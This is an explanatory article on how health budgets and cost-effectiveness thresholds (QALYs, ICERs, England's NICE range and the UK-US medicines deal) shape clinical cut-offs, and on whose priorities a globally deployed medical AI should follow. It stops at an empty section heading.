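# Whose priorities a globally deployed medical AI should follow when health care is scarce

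## Why a clinical recommendation depends on a budget

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps clinicians or patients make decisions about a person's health. Some systems produce a single number, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Others, built on language models, answer questions in ordinary prose and recommend tests, drugs and referrals. A company can offer the same system in many countries that differ widely in what they can spend on health care and whom they treat first. No country pays for every treatment that would help someone. Economists, ethicists and AI researchers therefore disagree about whether a widely used system should follow the individual patient's priorities, a single global standard, the local health system's priorities, or whichever priorities its users choose.

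Whether a doctor should prescribe a treatment can depend on what else the money could buy. Suppose a 52-year-old man sees his doctor about vague symptoms. An AI model estimates from his record that he has a 15% chance of having a particular illness, and no further test is available. A $500 course of medicine would help him if he has the illness and harm him slightly if he does not. His doctor and his health system both want the most health they can get from a fixed budget. Given the same record and estimate, the doctor should prescribe the medicine in a rich country but not in a poorer one, where $500 would buy other patients more health than he can expect to gain. The model is equally accurate in both countries, and neither doctor has made a medical mistake.

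### What a year of health costs

Health care is scarce when there isn't enough money, staff or equipment to provide everything that would help. A clinic with $10,000 for medicines can treat twenty people at $500 each or two hundred at $50. *Expensive care?*, a paper on the limits of intensive care, points out that when two life-saving treatments work equally well, choosing the cheaper one saves more lives. The opportunity cost of treating one patient is the health that other patients lose because the money or staff time was not spent on them. If a nurse spends the afternoon on one long consultation, the opportunity cost is what the people still in the waiting room would have gained from being seen.

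Comparing such losses across diseases requires a common unit. Economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or a longer time in poorer health that is valued equally. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany* (Dressel, Fath and colleagues, 2025), a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs, gave a year of life after a stroke a weight of about 0.88, so ten such years equal about 8.8 QALYs. Such weights come from people's stated preferences. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for eliciting them, including the time trade-off, in which researchers ask how much time in good health a person would accept in place of a longer time in a worse state. Someone who finds eight years in good health as attractive as ten years with a condition gives that condition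 a weight of 0.8. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) instead measures loss, with one DALY equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A death that comes ten years early counts as ten DALYs, which a programme averts if it prevents that death.

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal study of whether a treatment or test is worth funding in a given health system. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for the National Health Service. Such a study usually turns on the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

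ICER = extra cost / extra QALYs

A new drug that costs $6,000 more than the old one and adds 0.2 QALYs has an ICER of $30,000 per QALY. Whether that is good value depends on the threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY, which formulas abbreviate to k. Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016), in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, argue that k should reflect opportunity cost: it should be the sum whose removal would leave the system producing one QALY fewer. They illustrate this with a threshold of $1,000 and an intervention whose ICER is $100. Every $1,000 spent on the intervention costs patients elsewhere one QALY and gains ten, so the population comes out nine ahead. The same subtraction works for any treatment:

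net health benefit = QALYs gained − cost / k

The last term is the health that other people forgo when money is spent on the drug. If k is $50,000, the $6,000 drug adds 0.2 QALYs and displaces 0.12, a net gain of 0.08. If k is $20,000, it displaces 0.3, a net loss of 0.1 for the population, even though every patient who takes the drug is better off.

Woods and colleagues distinguish k from the amount of other consumption that people would give up for a year of health. They treat k as a fact about what a health system's spending produces, and the other amount as a question of value. But k is hard to establish, and the figures that authorities announce often differ from it.

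### From a probability to a decision

A medical decision depends on the probability of each outcome and on the value placed on it, which decision analysts call its utility. An AI model that reports a 15% probability supplies only the first. Yu and colleagues recount how analysts brought this separation into medicine decades ago, and they give the example of a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor, the boy and the insurer could all accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether he should get growth hormone. The doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a gain in height that will probably be small or nil. The boy might think even a chance of two centimetres is worth the trouble, and the insurer may agree with neither.

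In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer. Let B be the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease, H the harm to someone who does not, and p the probability of disease. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. These are equal when p is H / (B + H), and above that probability the patient should have the treatment.

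Nothing in that rule refers to money. To bring it in, measure B and H in QALYs, call the price of treatment C, and subtract the health that C would have produced elsewhere. The net health benefit of treating is then

p × B − (1 − p) × H − C/k

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero. Gathering the terms in p gives the cut-off:

p* = (H + C/k) / (B + H)

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) reaches an equivalent expression in money, with willingness to pay for a QALY in place of k. In the formula, price behaves like an extra harm. The health system pays it for everyone it treats, ill or well, and other patients bear the harm.

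The arithmetic for the man with the 15% estimate uses invented figures throughout. The medicine gives a person who has the illness 0.10 QALYs, or about five weeks of full health. A person who takes it without having the illness loses 0.005 QALYs, or just under two days.

| Threshold k, per QALY | QALYs displaced by $500 | p* at a price of $500 | Treat at 15%? | p* at a price of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
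| $100,000 | 0.005 | 9.5% | Yes | 5.2% |
| $25,000 | 0.02 | 23.8% | No | 6.7% |
| $2,000 | 0.25 | Above 100% | No | 28.6% |

At a 15% probability of illness, the medicine's expected gain is 0.01075 QALYs, so treating the man costs about $46,500 per QALY. That is below the first system's threshold but above the second's. In the third system, spending $500 displaces care worth 0.25 QALYs, which is more than the medicine gives even to a person who certainly has the illness, so that system should treat nobody at this price. Better diagnosis would not change that, but a price below $200 would. At $50, the third system should treat people whose probability of illness exceeds 28.6%. That still excludes the man at 15%, although the second system would now treat him.

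If the doctor leaves out cost, the cut-off falls to 4.8% and the patient gets the medicine in all three countries. Much of the dispute between the rival views is about whether a doctor, or a machine that advises the doctor, should take C/k into account. A more accurate model does not settle this dispute. Better data might move this patient's estimate from 15% to 3% or to 60%, but the cut-off depends on B, H, C and k.

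The patient's own values also enter the calculation, separately from the budget. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a person minds the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease. In their version, a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. A model's recommendation can therefore be wrong for a patient if it reflects the wrong values or assumes the wrong budget.

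Budgets affect who gets a test as well as who gets a drug. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their method to give two cut-offs for the probability of illness. Below the lower cut-off, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Böttcher and Felder show that the range between them narrows as the test becomes more expensive or more harmful. Suppose a $100 test for the illness treated by the $500 medicine correctly classifies 90% of people who are ill and 90% of people who are well. By their formulas, the first system should start testing at a probability of about 2.3% and the second at about 8.7%. A patient with a 5% probability of illness would get the test in the first system but be sent home without it in the second.

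The formula works only if the "illness" is something the patient has now. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors often apply it where the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, and so count that event twice, once as a probability and once as an outcome. For those cases, the researchers take the underlying condition as given and set the cut-off on the risk of the event, so that treatment is warranted when that risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug prevents a quarter of events and does harm equivalent to a 1% chance of an event, the cut-off is 4%. Price can be added to the harm, as before.

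### Cut-offs for the same drugs

Doctors have long used such cut-offs in preventing heart attacks and strokes. They estimate a person's risk over ten years from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and similar facts, and offer drugs above a certain level. The World Health Organization (WHO) guideline *Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (2007) suggested, for illustration, that ministries and insurers might begin intensive treatment at a 20% risk where resources were high, 30% where they were medium and 40% where they were low. A person at 25% would qualify only where resources were high. WHO warned that a 40% cut-off would deny most people the chance to prevent or delay a first heart attack or stroke, but that a lower one might not be feasible in low-income countries. It also noted that countries had tended to lower their cut-offs as drug prices fell, especially the prices of statins, the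 main cholesterol-lowering drugs. This is the change from the middle column of the table to the last. WHO's later guidance for primary care, the *HEARTS technical package for cardiovascular disease management in primary health care* (2020), lists treatment thresholds among the matters "best defined in the local context".

The effect of k is clearest when researchers hold the country fixed and vary only the price of a QALY. *Treating more adults with statins would be cost-effective way to boost heart health* (2015), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how Ankur Pandya and colleagues did this for statins in the United States. The American guideline's risk cut-off of 7.5% cost $37,000 per QALY. If society would pay up to $100,000 per QALY, the best cut-off was 4%, and at $150,000 it was 3%. *Health economics assessment of statin therapy initiation thresholds for atherosclerosis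 prevention* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that in China a stricter limit on cost per QALY favoured a higher risk cut-off.

The American result was also very sensitive to how much people dislike taking a pill every day. For Germany, Dressel and colleagues assumed that taking the drug has no effect on quality of life. They estimated that treating people with a risk of 7.5% or more costs €410 per QALY when treatment starts at age 25, and €3,620 when it starts at age 70. These low figures count against the rule that Germany's statutory insurers had followed, which covered statins for people without existing vascular disease only above a 20% risk. But assuming that pill-taking has no effect on quality of life is a value judgement as well as a modelling convenience. The benefit to any one person at low risk is small, so even a slight daily nuisance could cancel much of it.

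Neighbouring countries with similar means can also set different thresholds. Nguyen, Brown and colleagues (2024) list a 10% risk cut-off for England and Wales and 20% for Scotland, for the same statin, in *Risk treatment thresholds for initiating cardiovascular disease pharmacotherapy*. A man at 15% risk would have been offered treatment in England or Wales but not in Scotland. That gap has closed. After a revision of the Scottish risk score in 2024, the Scottish guideline body SIGN now defines high risk as 10% on its page for *Risk estimation and the prevention of cardiovascular disease*.

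Money does not explain all such variation. Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020) modelled 186 countries on benefit and harm alone in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*. They started from the premise that the right cut-off also depends on how common side effects are and how likely people are to die of something else first, and that both appear to vary between countries. In the formula, B and H can therefore differ between countries even if C and k do not.

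### Alerts, rankings and "first-line"

Most medical software displays an alert or a list, but not the value of k built into it. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, a paper on risk prediction, shows how to work out the judgement behind a cut-off. A cut-off of 7.5% makes sense only if missing someone who will fall ill is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who will not. An engineer who sets an alert at 10% has chosen a ratio of 9 to 1, knowingly or not. For the invented medicine, the same calculation gives a ratio of 20 to 1 when cost is left out, 9.5 to 1 in the richest of the three systems and 3.2 to 1 in the middle one, although the drug's medical effects are identical in all three cases.

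McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the best cut-off for a diagnostic test depends on whether the physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or the information the test yields. Some developers of AI tools make this choice explicitly. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* describes a tool for a children's hospital in Cambodia that predicts whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. Its developers chose not to set the cut-off for the greatest accuracy, because the tool's two possible errors have different consequences for health and for spending. They based the cut-off on willingness to pay, since the future cost of antibiotic resistance is so hard to quantify.

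Scarcity can also determine a cut-off when no price is involved. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* concerns software that identifies newly admitted hospital patients who may need palliative or end-of-life care. The researchers looked for cut-offs that would raise an alert for 5% to 20% of patients, which they thought was a reasonable workload for staff. An alert rate of 10% meant about six alerts a day. A hospital with half the staff would need a higher cut-off, and patients just below it would miss a conversation that the better-staffed hospital would have offered them. The methodological guidance in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends that researchers choose the cut-off in discussion with clinicians and patients. It includes a warning that a single cut-off is unlikely to suit every setting, which applies to a tool sold worldwide with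 one factory setting.

Rankings work in the same way. Suppose two invented drugs treat the same condition. Drug A adds 0.30 QALYs and costs $200, while drug B adds 0.32 and costs $3,200. On health gain alone, B comes first. But its extra 0.02 QALYs cost an extra $3,000, an ICER of $150,000 per QALY, so A should come first in any system with a lower threshold. Software that gives B as the first-line treatment, the one to try before others, has in effect ignored price or used a k above $150,000, even if neither cost nor country appears in its answer. A guideline committee may also have chosen its first-line drug with one country's prices in mind, and readers elsewhere then see the recommendation without those prices.

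### Where values enter a language model

Yu and colleagues describe two stages in making a language model, a program that generates text. In pre-training, the company building the model trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The medical guidelines, journals and web pages in that text contain assumptions about cost and benefit, and the company favours some of those assumptions over others when it chooses what to include. In fine-tuning, people write model answers for it to imitate and rank its attempts from better to worse, and further training pushes it towards the kind of answer they preferred. This group can be small; OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. If the raters prefer answers that offer one more scan, the model will tend to offer it.

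Finally, the deployer, meaning the hospital, insurer, ministry or firm that uses the model, can give it instructions, such as which drugs are in stock or whose interests to consider. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, the case of the short 14-year-old three times, each time telling it to take a different role: his doctor, his insurer or his parents.

A ministry that dislikes the cut-off in a risk calculator can find the number and change it, but a language model has no such number to edit. An answer such as "I would start treatment now" doesn't show the probability, benefit, harm or price of a QALY behind it, and Yu and colleagues call the path from question to answer inscrutable. If a deployer gives no instruction about priorities, the model still makes recommendations, and the tradeoffs in them, its default priorities, are whatever training happened to produce.

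## How health systems differ in thresholds and values

The three invented health systems in the earlier example would pay $100,000, $25,000 and $2,000 for an extra QALY. Real systems differ by more than that. *Determining the efficiency path to universal health coverage* (Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues, 2023) estimates thresholds for 174 countries, ranging from $87 per QALY in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to $95,958 in the United States. That is a ratio of about 1,100 to 1, although income per person differs by a factor of about 110. At $87 per QALY, the $500 course of medicine would displace care worth nearly six years of full health.

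### Estimates for 174 countries

Few countries have the data to measure what a little more health spending produces, so Pichon-Riviere and colleagues designed a method that needs only widely available national statistics. It starts from a target: how fast a country is willing to let health spending per person rise, and how much longer it expects people to live as a result. The threshold is the average price per QALY at which new treatments would keep the country on that path:

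k = (g × E × L) / (ΔL × q)

Here E is yearly health spending per person and g is its yearly growth. ΔL is the year's gain in life expectancy, L is life expectancy after that gain, and q is healthy life expectancy as a share of life expectancy. The numerator is the extra yearly spending added up over a lifetime, and the denominator is the healthy life gained. For India, growth of 2.6% on spending of $64 is $1.66 a year, or about $116 over a life of 70 years. The expected gain is 0.28 years of life, worth about 0.24 QALYs, so the threshold is roughly $480 per QALY, close to the published figure of $487.

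Most governments have no such targets, so the researchers assumed that each of these countries would want to follow the median path of countries at its income level between 2010 and 2019.

| Country | Health spending per person | Estimated threshold per QALY | Threshold as a multiple of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10,921 | $95,958 | 1.47 |
| United Kingdom | $4,313 | $37,952 | 0.88 |
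| South Korea | $2,625 | $23,285 | 0.73 |
| Brazil | $853 | $8,462 | 0.95 |
| Thailand | $296 | $2,909 | 0.37 |
| Kenya | $83 | $612 | 0.32 |
| India | $64 | $487 | 0.24 |
| Ethiopia | $27 | $124 | 0.14 |
| DR Congo | $21 | $87 | 0.15 |

All amounts are in 2019 US dollars. In 168 of the 174 countries, the threshold per QALY is below one year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The thresholds per year of life, without adjustment for health, range from $78 to $80,529. Poor countries have low thresholds even relative to their incomes. The median is 24% of GDP per person in low-income countries and 68% in high-income ones, partly because poorer countries typically spend a smaller share of GDP on health.

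These figures are useful for scale, but it's easy to read too much into any one of them. In high-income countries, every estimate falls between 7.6 and 9.1 times yearly health spending per person. The estimates use the same assumed growth in spending and life expectancy for all these countries, so the method is close to multiplying each country's health spending per person by a constant. A country that spends a lot will therefore have a high threshold even if it gets little for the money.

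Changing the spending target also changes the threshold substantially. Pichon-Riviere and colleagues show that if India aimed to raise health spending from about 3% to 5% of GDP within five years, its threshold would be $2,534 instead of $487. The threshold would rise on the day the government adopted the target, before anything had changed in Indian clinics. A threshold based on opportunity cost, as Woods and colleagues recommend, would not change that day.

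The researchers also say they did not try to establish causation. Schooling, housing and food help people live longer too, and if they account for much of the gain in life expectancy, a QALY costs more than the formula implies. But some of the growth in spending goes on things that don't lengthen life, such as higher wages for the same staff, which makes the formula overstate the cost. Pichon-Riviere and colleagues report that their results differ from those of other recent studies by less than 30% in most cases. The United Kingdom seems to be an exception. Their estimate of $37,952 per QALY was worth about £30,000 at 2019 exchange rates, more than twice the roughly £13,000 that economists have estimated from the National Health Service's spending and death rates, though that estimate uses older prices.

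### The rule of one to three times GDP

For years, many analysts used a rule of thumb from a WHO document instead of country estimates. An intervention was "very cost-effective" if it averted a DALY for less than the country's annual GDP per person, and "cost-effective" if it did so for less than three times that amount. GDP per person was easy to look up, and the thresholds rose as a country grew richer.

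The rule reflects what a year of healthy life might be worth to people, but a ministry with a fixed budget needs to know what its money would otherwise produce. In Kenya, three times GDP per person was about $5,700 in 2019. If the estimate of $612 is roughly right, and if a DALY averted is about the same amount of health as a QALY gained, a programme that just met this threshold would displace about nine years of healthy life for each one it provided. Ethiopia's threshold would have been about $2,570, equal to a year's health spending for 95 Ethiopians. A threshold that high also does little to help a ministry choose, because many programmes meet it and the ministry can afford only a few of them.

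Economists use "demand-side threshold" for what people would pay for health and "supply-side threshold" for what the health system gives up. Murphy, Griffin and colleagues (2026) see a use for both in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in policy and practice*. When people value a QALY at more than it costs the system to produce one, that is a reason to enlarge the health budget. But until the budget grows, approving treatments at the higher demand-side threshold reduces the population's health.

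Critics inside and outside WHO have warned for a decade against setting cost-effectiveness thresholds as multiples of GDP. Murphy and colleagues compared 47 official and semi-official guidelines for health technology assessment and found that eight countries still do this: China, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Latvia, Lithuania, Mexico and Poland. China's guideline recommends a threshold of one to three times GDP per person. The published estimate of what it costs the Chinese system to avert a DALY is 47% to 88% of GDP per person. If that estimate is sound, even the bottom of the official range is too high.

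A policy threshold, the figure an authority announces, can therefore be far from measured opportunity cost, the estimated cost at which the system now produces a QALY. Only 20 of the 46 countries compared state a policy threshold. Eight of those also have an estimate of opportunity cost, and the two figures match in three of them (Colombia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa). Slovakia uses a multiple of the average monthly wage. For another eight, including England, Norway, the Netherlands and Thailand, Murphy and colleagues found no clear justification for the number in the guideline.

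### Whose QALYs, and whose costs

Systems also differ on whether every QALY should count equally. Norway and the Netherlands will both pay more per QALY for severe illness, a policy each would describe as priority for the worst off, but they define severity differently. Norwegian assessors count the healthy years that patients stand to lose under existing treatment, while Dutch assessors count those years as a share of patients' remaining healthy life. For example, one disease might take 30 of a 30-year-old woman's remaining 50 healthy years, and another might take five of an 80-year-old man's remaining six. Norway would rate her case as much more severe because she stands to lose 30 years to his five, but the Netherlands would rate his as more severe because he stands to lose 83% of his remaining healthy life to her 60%. The scale that the Dutch National Health Care Institute set out in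 2015 has ceilings of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY, depending on severity. Under that scale, his treatment could cost up to €80,000 per QALY and hers up to €50,000.

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted three ranked principles for health care: human dignity first, then need and solidarity, then cost-effectiveness. Dignity rules out ranking patients by their personal characteristics or their usefulness to society. Need and solidarity direct resources first to the people with the greatest needs. Swedish assessors calculate costs per QALY, but their guideline contains no explicit threshold, and they can accept a higher cost for treating a grave illness than for treating a mild one.

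Thailand, by contrast, has a published threshold. In 2013, the committee for its national list of essential medicines adopted 160,000 baht per QALY, or roughly $5,000, well above the $2,909 that Pichon-Riviere and colleagues estimate. Thai policymakers have also considered more than cost-effectiveness. The country's public insurance scheme began covering dialysis in 2008, at a cost per QALY several times what its economists considered good value, largely because kidney failure was bankrupting families, a harm that QALYs don't measure.

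German authorities refuse to use one threshold for all diseases. They first judge how much a new drug adds to existing treatments for the same condition, and insurers and the manufacturer then negotiate a price on that basis. Germany's assessment institute developed a method of economic evaluation that likewise compares costs and benefits within a disease area, so it can't be used to decide whether money should move from arthritis to cancer.

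In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what to cover or how much to pay. The objection is that QALYs can penalise disability. Ten extra years for someone whose condition has a weight of 0.6 count as six QALYs, while the same ten years for someone in full health count as ten. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which allowed Medicare to negotiate some drug prices, similarly bars officials from using evidence in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's. Private bodies may still use cost-per-QALY thresholds, and the American threshold in Murphy and colleagues' comparison comes from one of them, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review.

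None of this removes opportunity cost, which researchers have also estimated for Germany, Sweden and the United States. Health systems differ in whether officials openly compare one patient's gain with another's loss, and on what scale.

Health systems also disagree about which costs to include. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison, 21 guidelines include only the public payer's spending, while 12 countries recommend a societal perspective that adds costs such as travel and lost work. Suppose a ministry closes village clinics and treats diabetes at a district hospital. The payer's costs may fall while patients lose a day's wages and a bus fare at every visit. An analysis limited to the payer's spending would then show a saving, even if the change caused a loss once patients' costs were included.

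### England's threshold and the trade deal

A threshold can change for reasons that have little to do with health economics, as it has in England. NICE had no explicit threshold when the government created it in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected its committees' past decisions. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) describes the range as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. The range matters because the NHS in England must normally fund a medicine within three months of NICE's final recommendation.

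NICE has applied its threshold range flexibly. It has allowed higher prices for severe conditions and where health inequalities are large, and it uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. The range was not based on measurement. Economists later compared differences in local NHS spending with differences in death rates, and their central estimate was that the NHS gains one QALY for every £12,936 it spends, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000. On the central estimate, spending £1 million on medicines at £20,000 per QALY gains 50 QALYs but displaces about 77 that the money would have gained elsewhere in the NHS.

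The measured evidence therefore supported a lower threshold, but on 1 December 2025 the government announced a higher one alongside a medicines deal with the United States. Britain obtained tariff-free access for its pharmaceutical exports for three years. In return it agreed to pay more for new medicines, partly by raising NICE's range to £25,000 to £35,000. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) write in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the decision followed American threats of trade measures and warnings from drug companies that they would take investment elsewhere. Some supporters of a rise had argued that the old range needed to catch up with inflation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues answer that a threshold based on opportunity cost should change when the NHS becomes more or less productive, which inflation alone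 doesn't show.

Ministers could not order the change themselves, because only NICE's board could alter the threshold, and the board's legal duties concern health and social care. The government therefore proposed letting the health secretary direct NICE on the threshold alone, arguing that elected politicians should decide how much public money goes on medicines because they can weigh trade and investment against health. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76% of the 203 respondents to its consultation opposed letting NICE skip its own consultation after a ministerial direction, and that many objected to the power altogether. Businesses were much more likely than individuals to support applying the power across NICE's guidance. The government went ahead in March 2026. Ministers can now set the threshold for appraisals of medicines and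 other technologies, but they cannot tell NICE what to conclude about a particular drug. The threshold they set binds NICE's committees, though it is disputed whether a figure set in this way deserves deference.

The new range has applied to new and ongoing appraisals since April 2026. NICE does not apply it to medicines it has already rejected, although a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has significant new evidence. The change did not at first cover NICE's guidelines or its evaluations of digital products. If a language model was trained mainly on older text, its training data will contain the old range of £20,000 to £30,000 far more often than the current one.

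The headline numbers understate the shift because the deal also changes how NICE converts patients' descriptions of their health into QALYs. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill) points out that the new method will credit medicines with more QALYs for the same benefit. If this raised a £6,000 drug's measured gain from 0.20 to 0.22 QALYs, its ICER would fall from £30,000 to about £27,300. The government also cut the share of sales revenue that companies repay to the NHS on newer branded medicines from 23% in 2025 to 14.5%, and committed to raising spending on new medicines from 0.3% to at least 0.6% of GDP by 2036.

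### Three to five medicines, or 4,500 deaths

NICE (2025) expected the higher range to let it recommend three to five medicines or new uses a year on top of the 70 or so it already approved. By July the count was already higher. Writing to a parliamentary committee that month as health secretary, Murray (2026) listed nine medicines approved since April that NICE would probably have turned down before, including treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and for a brain tumour that affects children. Marshall (2026) reported the drug industry's trade association's November estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit.

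Nobody can list the patients whose care is displaced in the same way. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher that, if new medicines cost the NHS in England an extra £1 billion a year, the displaced care would lead to about 4,500 additional deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs each year. This assumes that the NHS receives no extra money and that what it cuts is about as productive as the care that past budget changes affected. The result also depends on the estimate of opportunity cost. A loss of 120,000 QALYs implies that the NHS produces one for about £8,300. At £13,000 per QALY, the same £1 billion would displace about 77,000.

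Cross and colleagues extended this reasoning to 2036. Assuming that the government would meet its spending targets, they estimated a cumulative cost in England of £44.7 billion and 229,000 excess deaths. Their cost of £153,000 per death averted would mean about 6,500 deaths per £1 billion, more than 40% higher than the critics' other figure of 4,500.

Murray rejected these estimates. The government expects the deal to cost about £1 billion in England in total over the current spending period, although Murray accepted that the additional costs will be larger later. Murray also objected that the critics assume the money will come from frontline services, and that they leave out both the patients who gain from new medicines and what would have happened without a deal. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to Cross and colleagues, adds that drug prices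 often fall by more than 90% once patents and other protections expire, so the NHS continues to benefit at low cost for decades. It also argues that almost any large item of NHS spending appears to cause deaths if an analyst counts only what the money could have done elsewhere. As an example, it applies Cross and colleagues' method to the recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

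The objection is correct that the policy should be judged by health gained minus health displaced. But on the critics' assumptions about the budget, the losses still exceed the gains. If all of an extra £1 billion bought new health at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, patients would gain between 29,000 and 40,000 QALYs, while about 77,000 would be lost elsewhere at £13,000 per QALY. Any of the money spent on higher prices for medicines the NHS would have bought anyway would gain nothing. The policy would break even only if the true opportunity cost were about twice the central estimate, or if the later fall in drug prices and the benefits outside health care were large. Those benefits may be real, and a government may reasonably care about them, but the official analysis that would show their size is not public. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit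 Office to examine whether the deal is good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

The deal's effects also depend heavily on whether the NHS gets a bigger budget. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert judged the trade side of the deal probably good for the economy, but warned that without matching investment in the NHS the new medicines could displace cost-effective care. Extra money would protect existing services, but spending it on the medicines would still mean forgoing other uses, as Murphy and colleagues note. For example, a minister with another £1 billion could instead spend it on shortening the wait for surgery.

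### When a donor pays

In many poorer countries, a foreign government or an international fund pays for part of the health care, so a clinic may work under two thresholds at once. The ministry's opportunity cost is what its own budget would otherwise produce, while the donor's is what its money would otherwise have bought, possibly for a different disease or in another country.

Suppose a ministry can produce a QALY for $150, while a donor that funds only HIV care has a next-best HIV programme that costs $500 per QALY. A new HIV drug at $400 per QALY is good value for the donor but poor value for the ministry. If the donor would otherwise spend the money abroad, the country should still accept the drug, because refusing it would not release $400 for measles vaccines. A donor's threshold can also be lower than the ministry's. A donor free to work anywhere might decline to pay $2,000 per QALY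 in Brazil because the same money would save more lives in Ethiopia, even though Brazil's ministry should be glad to pay that much.

Donated drugs still use local resources. If delivering enough of the HIV drug to gain one QALY takes $50 of a government nurse's time, which would have produced a third of a QALY elsewhere in the ministry's system, the country's net gain is two thirds of a QALY. The donor's accounts may not include this loss. A grant can also end while patients still need treatment, and the ministry must then either pay the full $400 per QALY for a drug it would not have chosen or stop supplying people who depend on it. When a nurse asks an AI model whether to start a patient on the drug, the right threshold depends on who is paying this year and who will be paying in five years.

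## The view that medical AI should serve the individual patient

One answer to the nurse's question is that an AI model should recommend whatever is best for the patient, regardless of who is paying, and that ministries, insurers and hospitals should set any limits. In the earlier formula, the model would leave out C/k, the health that the money could have produced for other people.

Doctors argued over this position long before anyone applied it to software. Norman Levinsky, chair of medicine at Boston University, defended it in "The Doctor's Master", a 1984 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, Ubel (2001) quotes and attacks Levinsky's claim that doctors must "do everything they believe may benefit each patient without regard to cost". Levinsky compared the doctor to a defence lawyer, who owes the client every lawful effort even if a long trial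 costs the public a great deal. He accepted that society may decide to spend less on health care and that doctors may advise it on how, but he held that a doctor treating a patient works for that patient alone.

Much of the case rests on trust. Patients who suspect their doctor of economising may keep quiet about a symptom or a risky habit, and get worse care as a result. They also have no way to distinguish "you don't need a scan" from "you aren't worth a scan", and Levinsky feared that doctors who weighed costs would slide from the first judgement to the second. A doctor deciding alone whether a benefit is too small to pay for may let the patient's age, disability or drinking settle the matter, and the notes will record a clinical judgement. Newspapers and courts could attack a published ministry rule against treating people over 85, but they cannot attack a referral that a doctor quietly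 never made.

### Useless, harmful and poor-value care

An adviser who ignored cost would still advise against treatment quite often. For the man with vague symptoms, the cut-off for giving the $500 medicine was a 4.8% probability of illness with cost left out, and 23.8% in the system that pays up to $25,000 per QALY. If his probability were 3%, a model that served only him should advise against treatment. He loses out because of the budget only if his probability falls between the two cut-offs, as it does at 15%.

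Hurst and Danis (2007), in *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment*, make the same distinction in end-of-life care. Stopping a treatment that would do a dying patient more harm than good is ordinary medicine. It becomes rationing when the treatment would do slightly more good than harm and the doctor forgoes it because the good is too small.

A patient-first AI can also advise against useless care without appealing to the budget. Ubel criticizes clinicians who order MRI scans for new shoulder pain without asking a radiologist, and routine X-rays that have almost no clinical value. Weiner and Rice (2001), in *Cutting Healthcare Costs without Rationing at the Bedside*, reply that wasteful and unproven care is a reason to educate doctors, and they are right about those examples. Another reply to Ubel, *Bedside Rationing by Physicians* (2001), argues that Canadian and American health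 care contain so much waste that debating rationing distracts from removing it. A patient-first AI could therefore save a lot of money without withholding anything of value.

But some expensive care is slightly better than the cheaper alternative. Omeprazole relieves acid reflux better than the older and cheaper cimetidine. Yearly eye examinations for people with mild diabetes prevent slightly more blindness than examinations every two or three years. *The unbearable rightness of bedside rationing* (Ubel and Arnold, 1995) opens with an internist who orders an older contrast dye despite knowing that a newer one is less likely to cause serious side effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the newer dye costs $100 more and spares one patient in 10,000 a serious reaction. Each decision involves only $100, but the hospital would spend an average of $1 million to prevent one reaction. An AI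 that called the newer dye "unnecessary" would be presenting a judgement about money as a medical one.

### From the doctor to the machine

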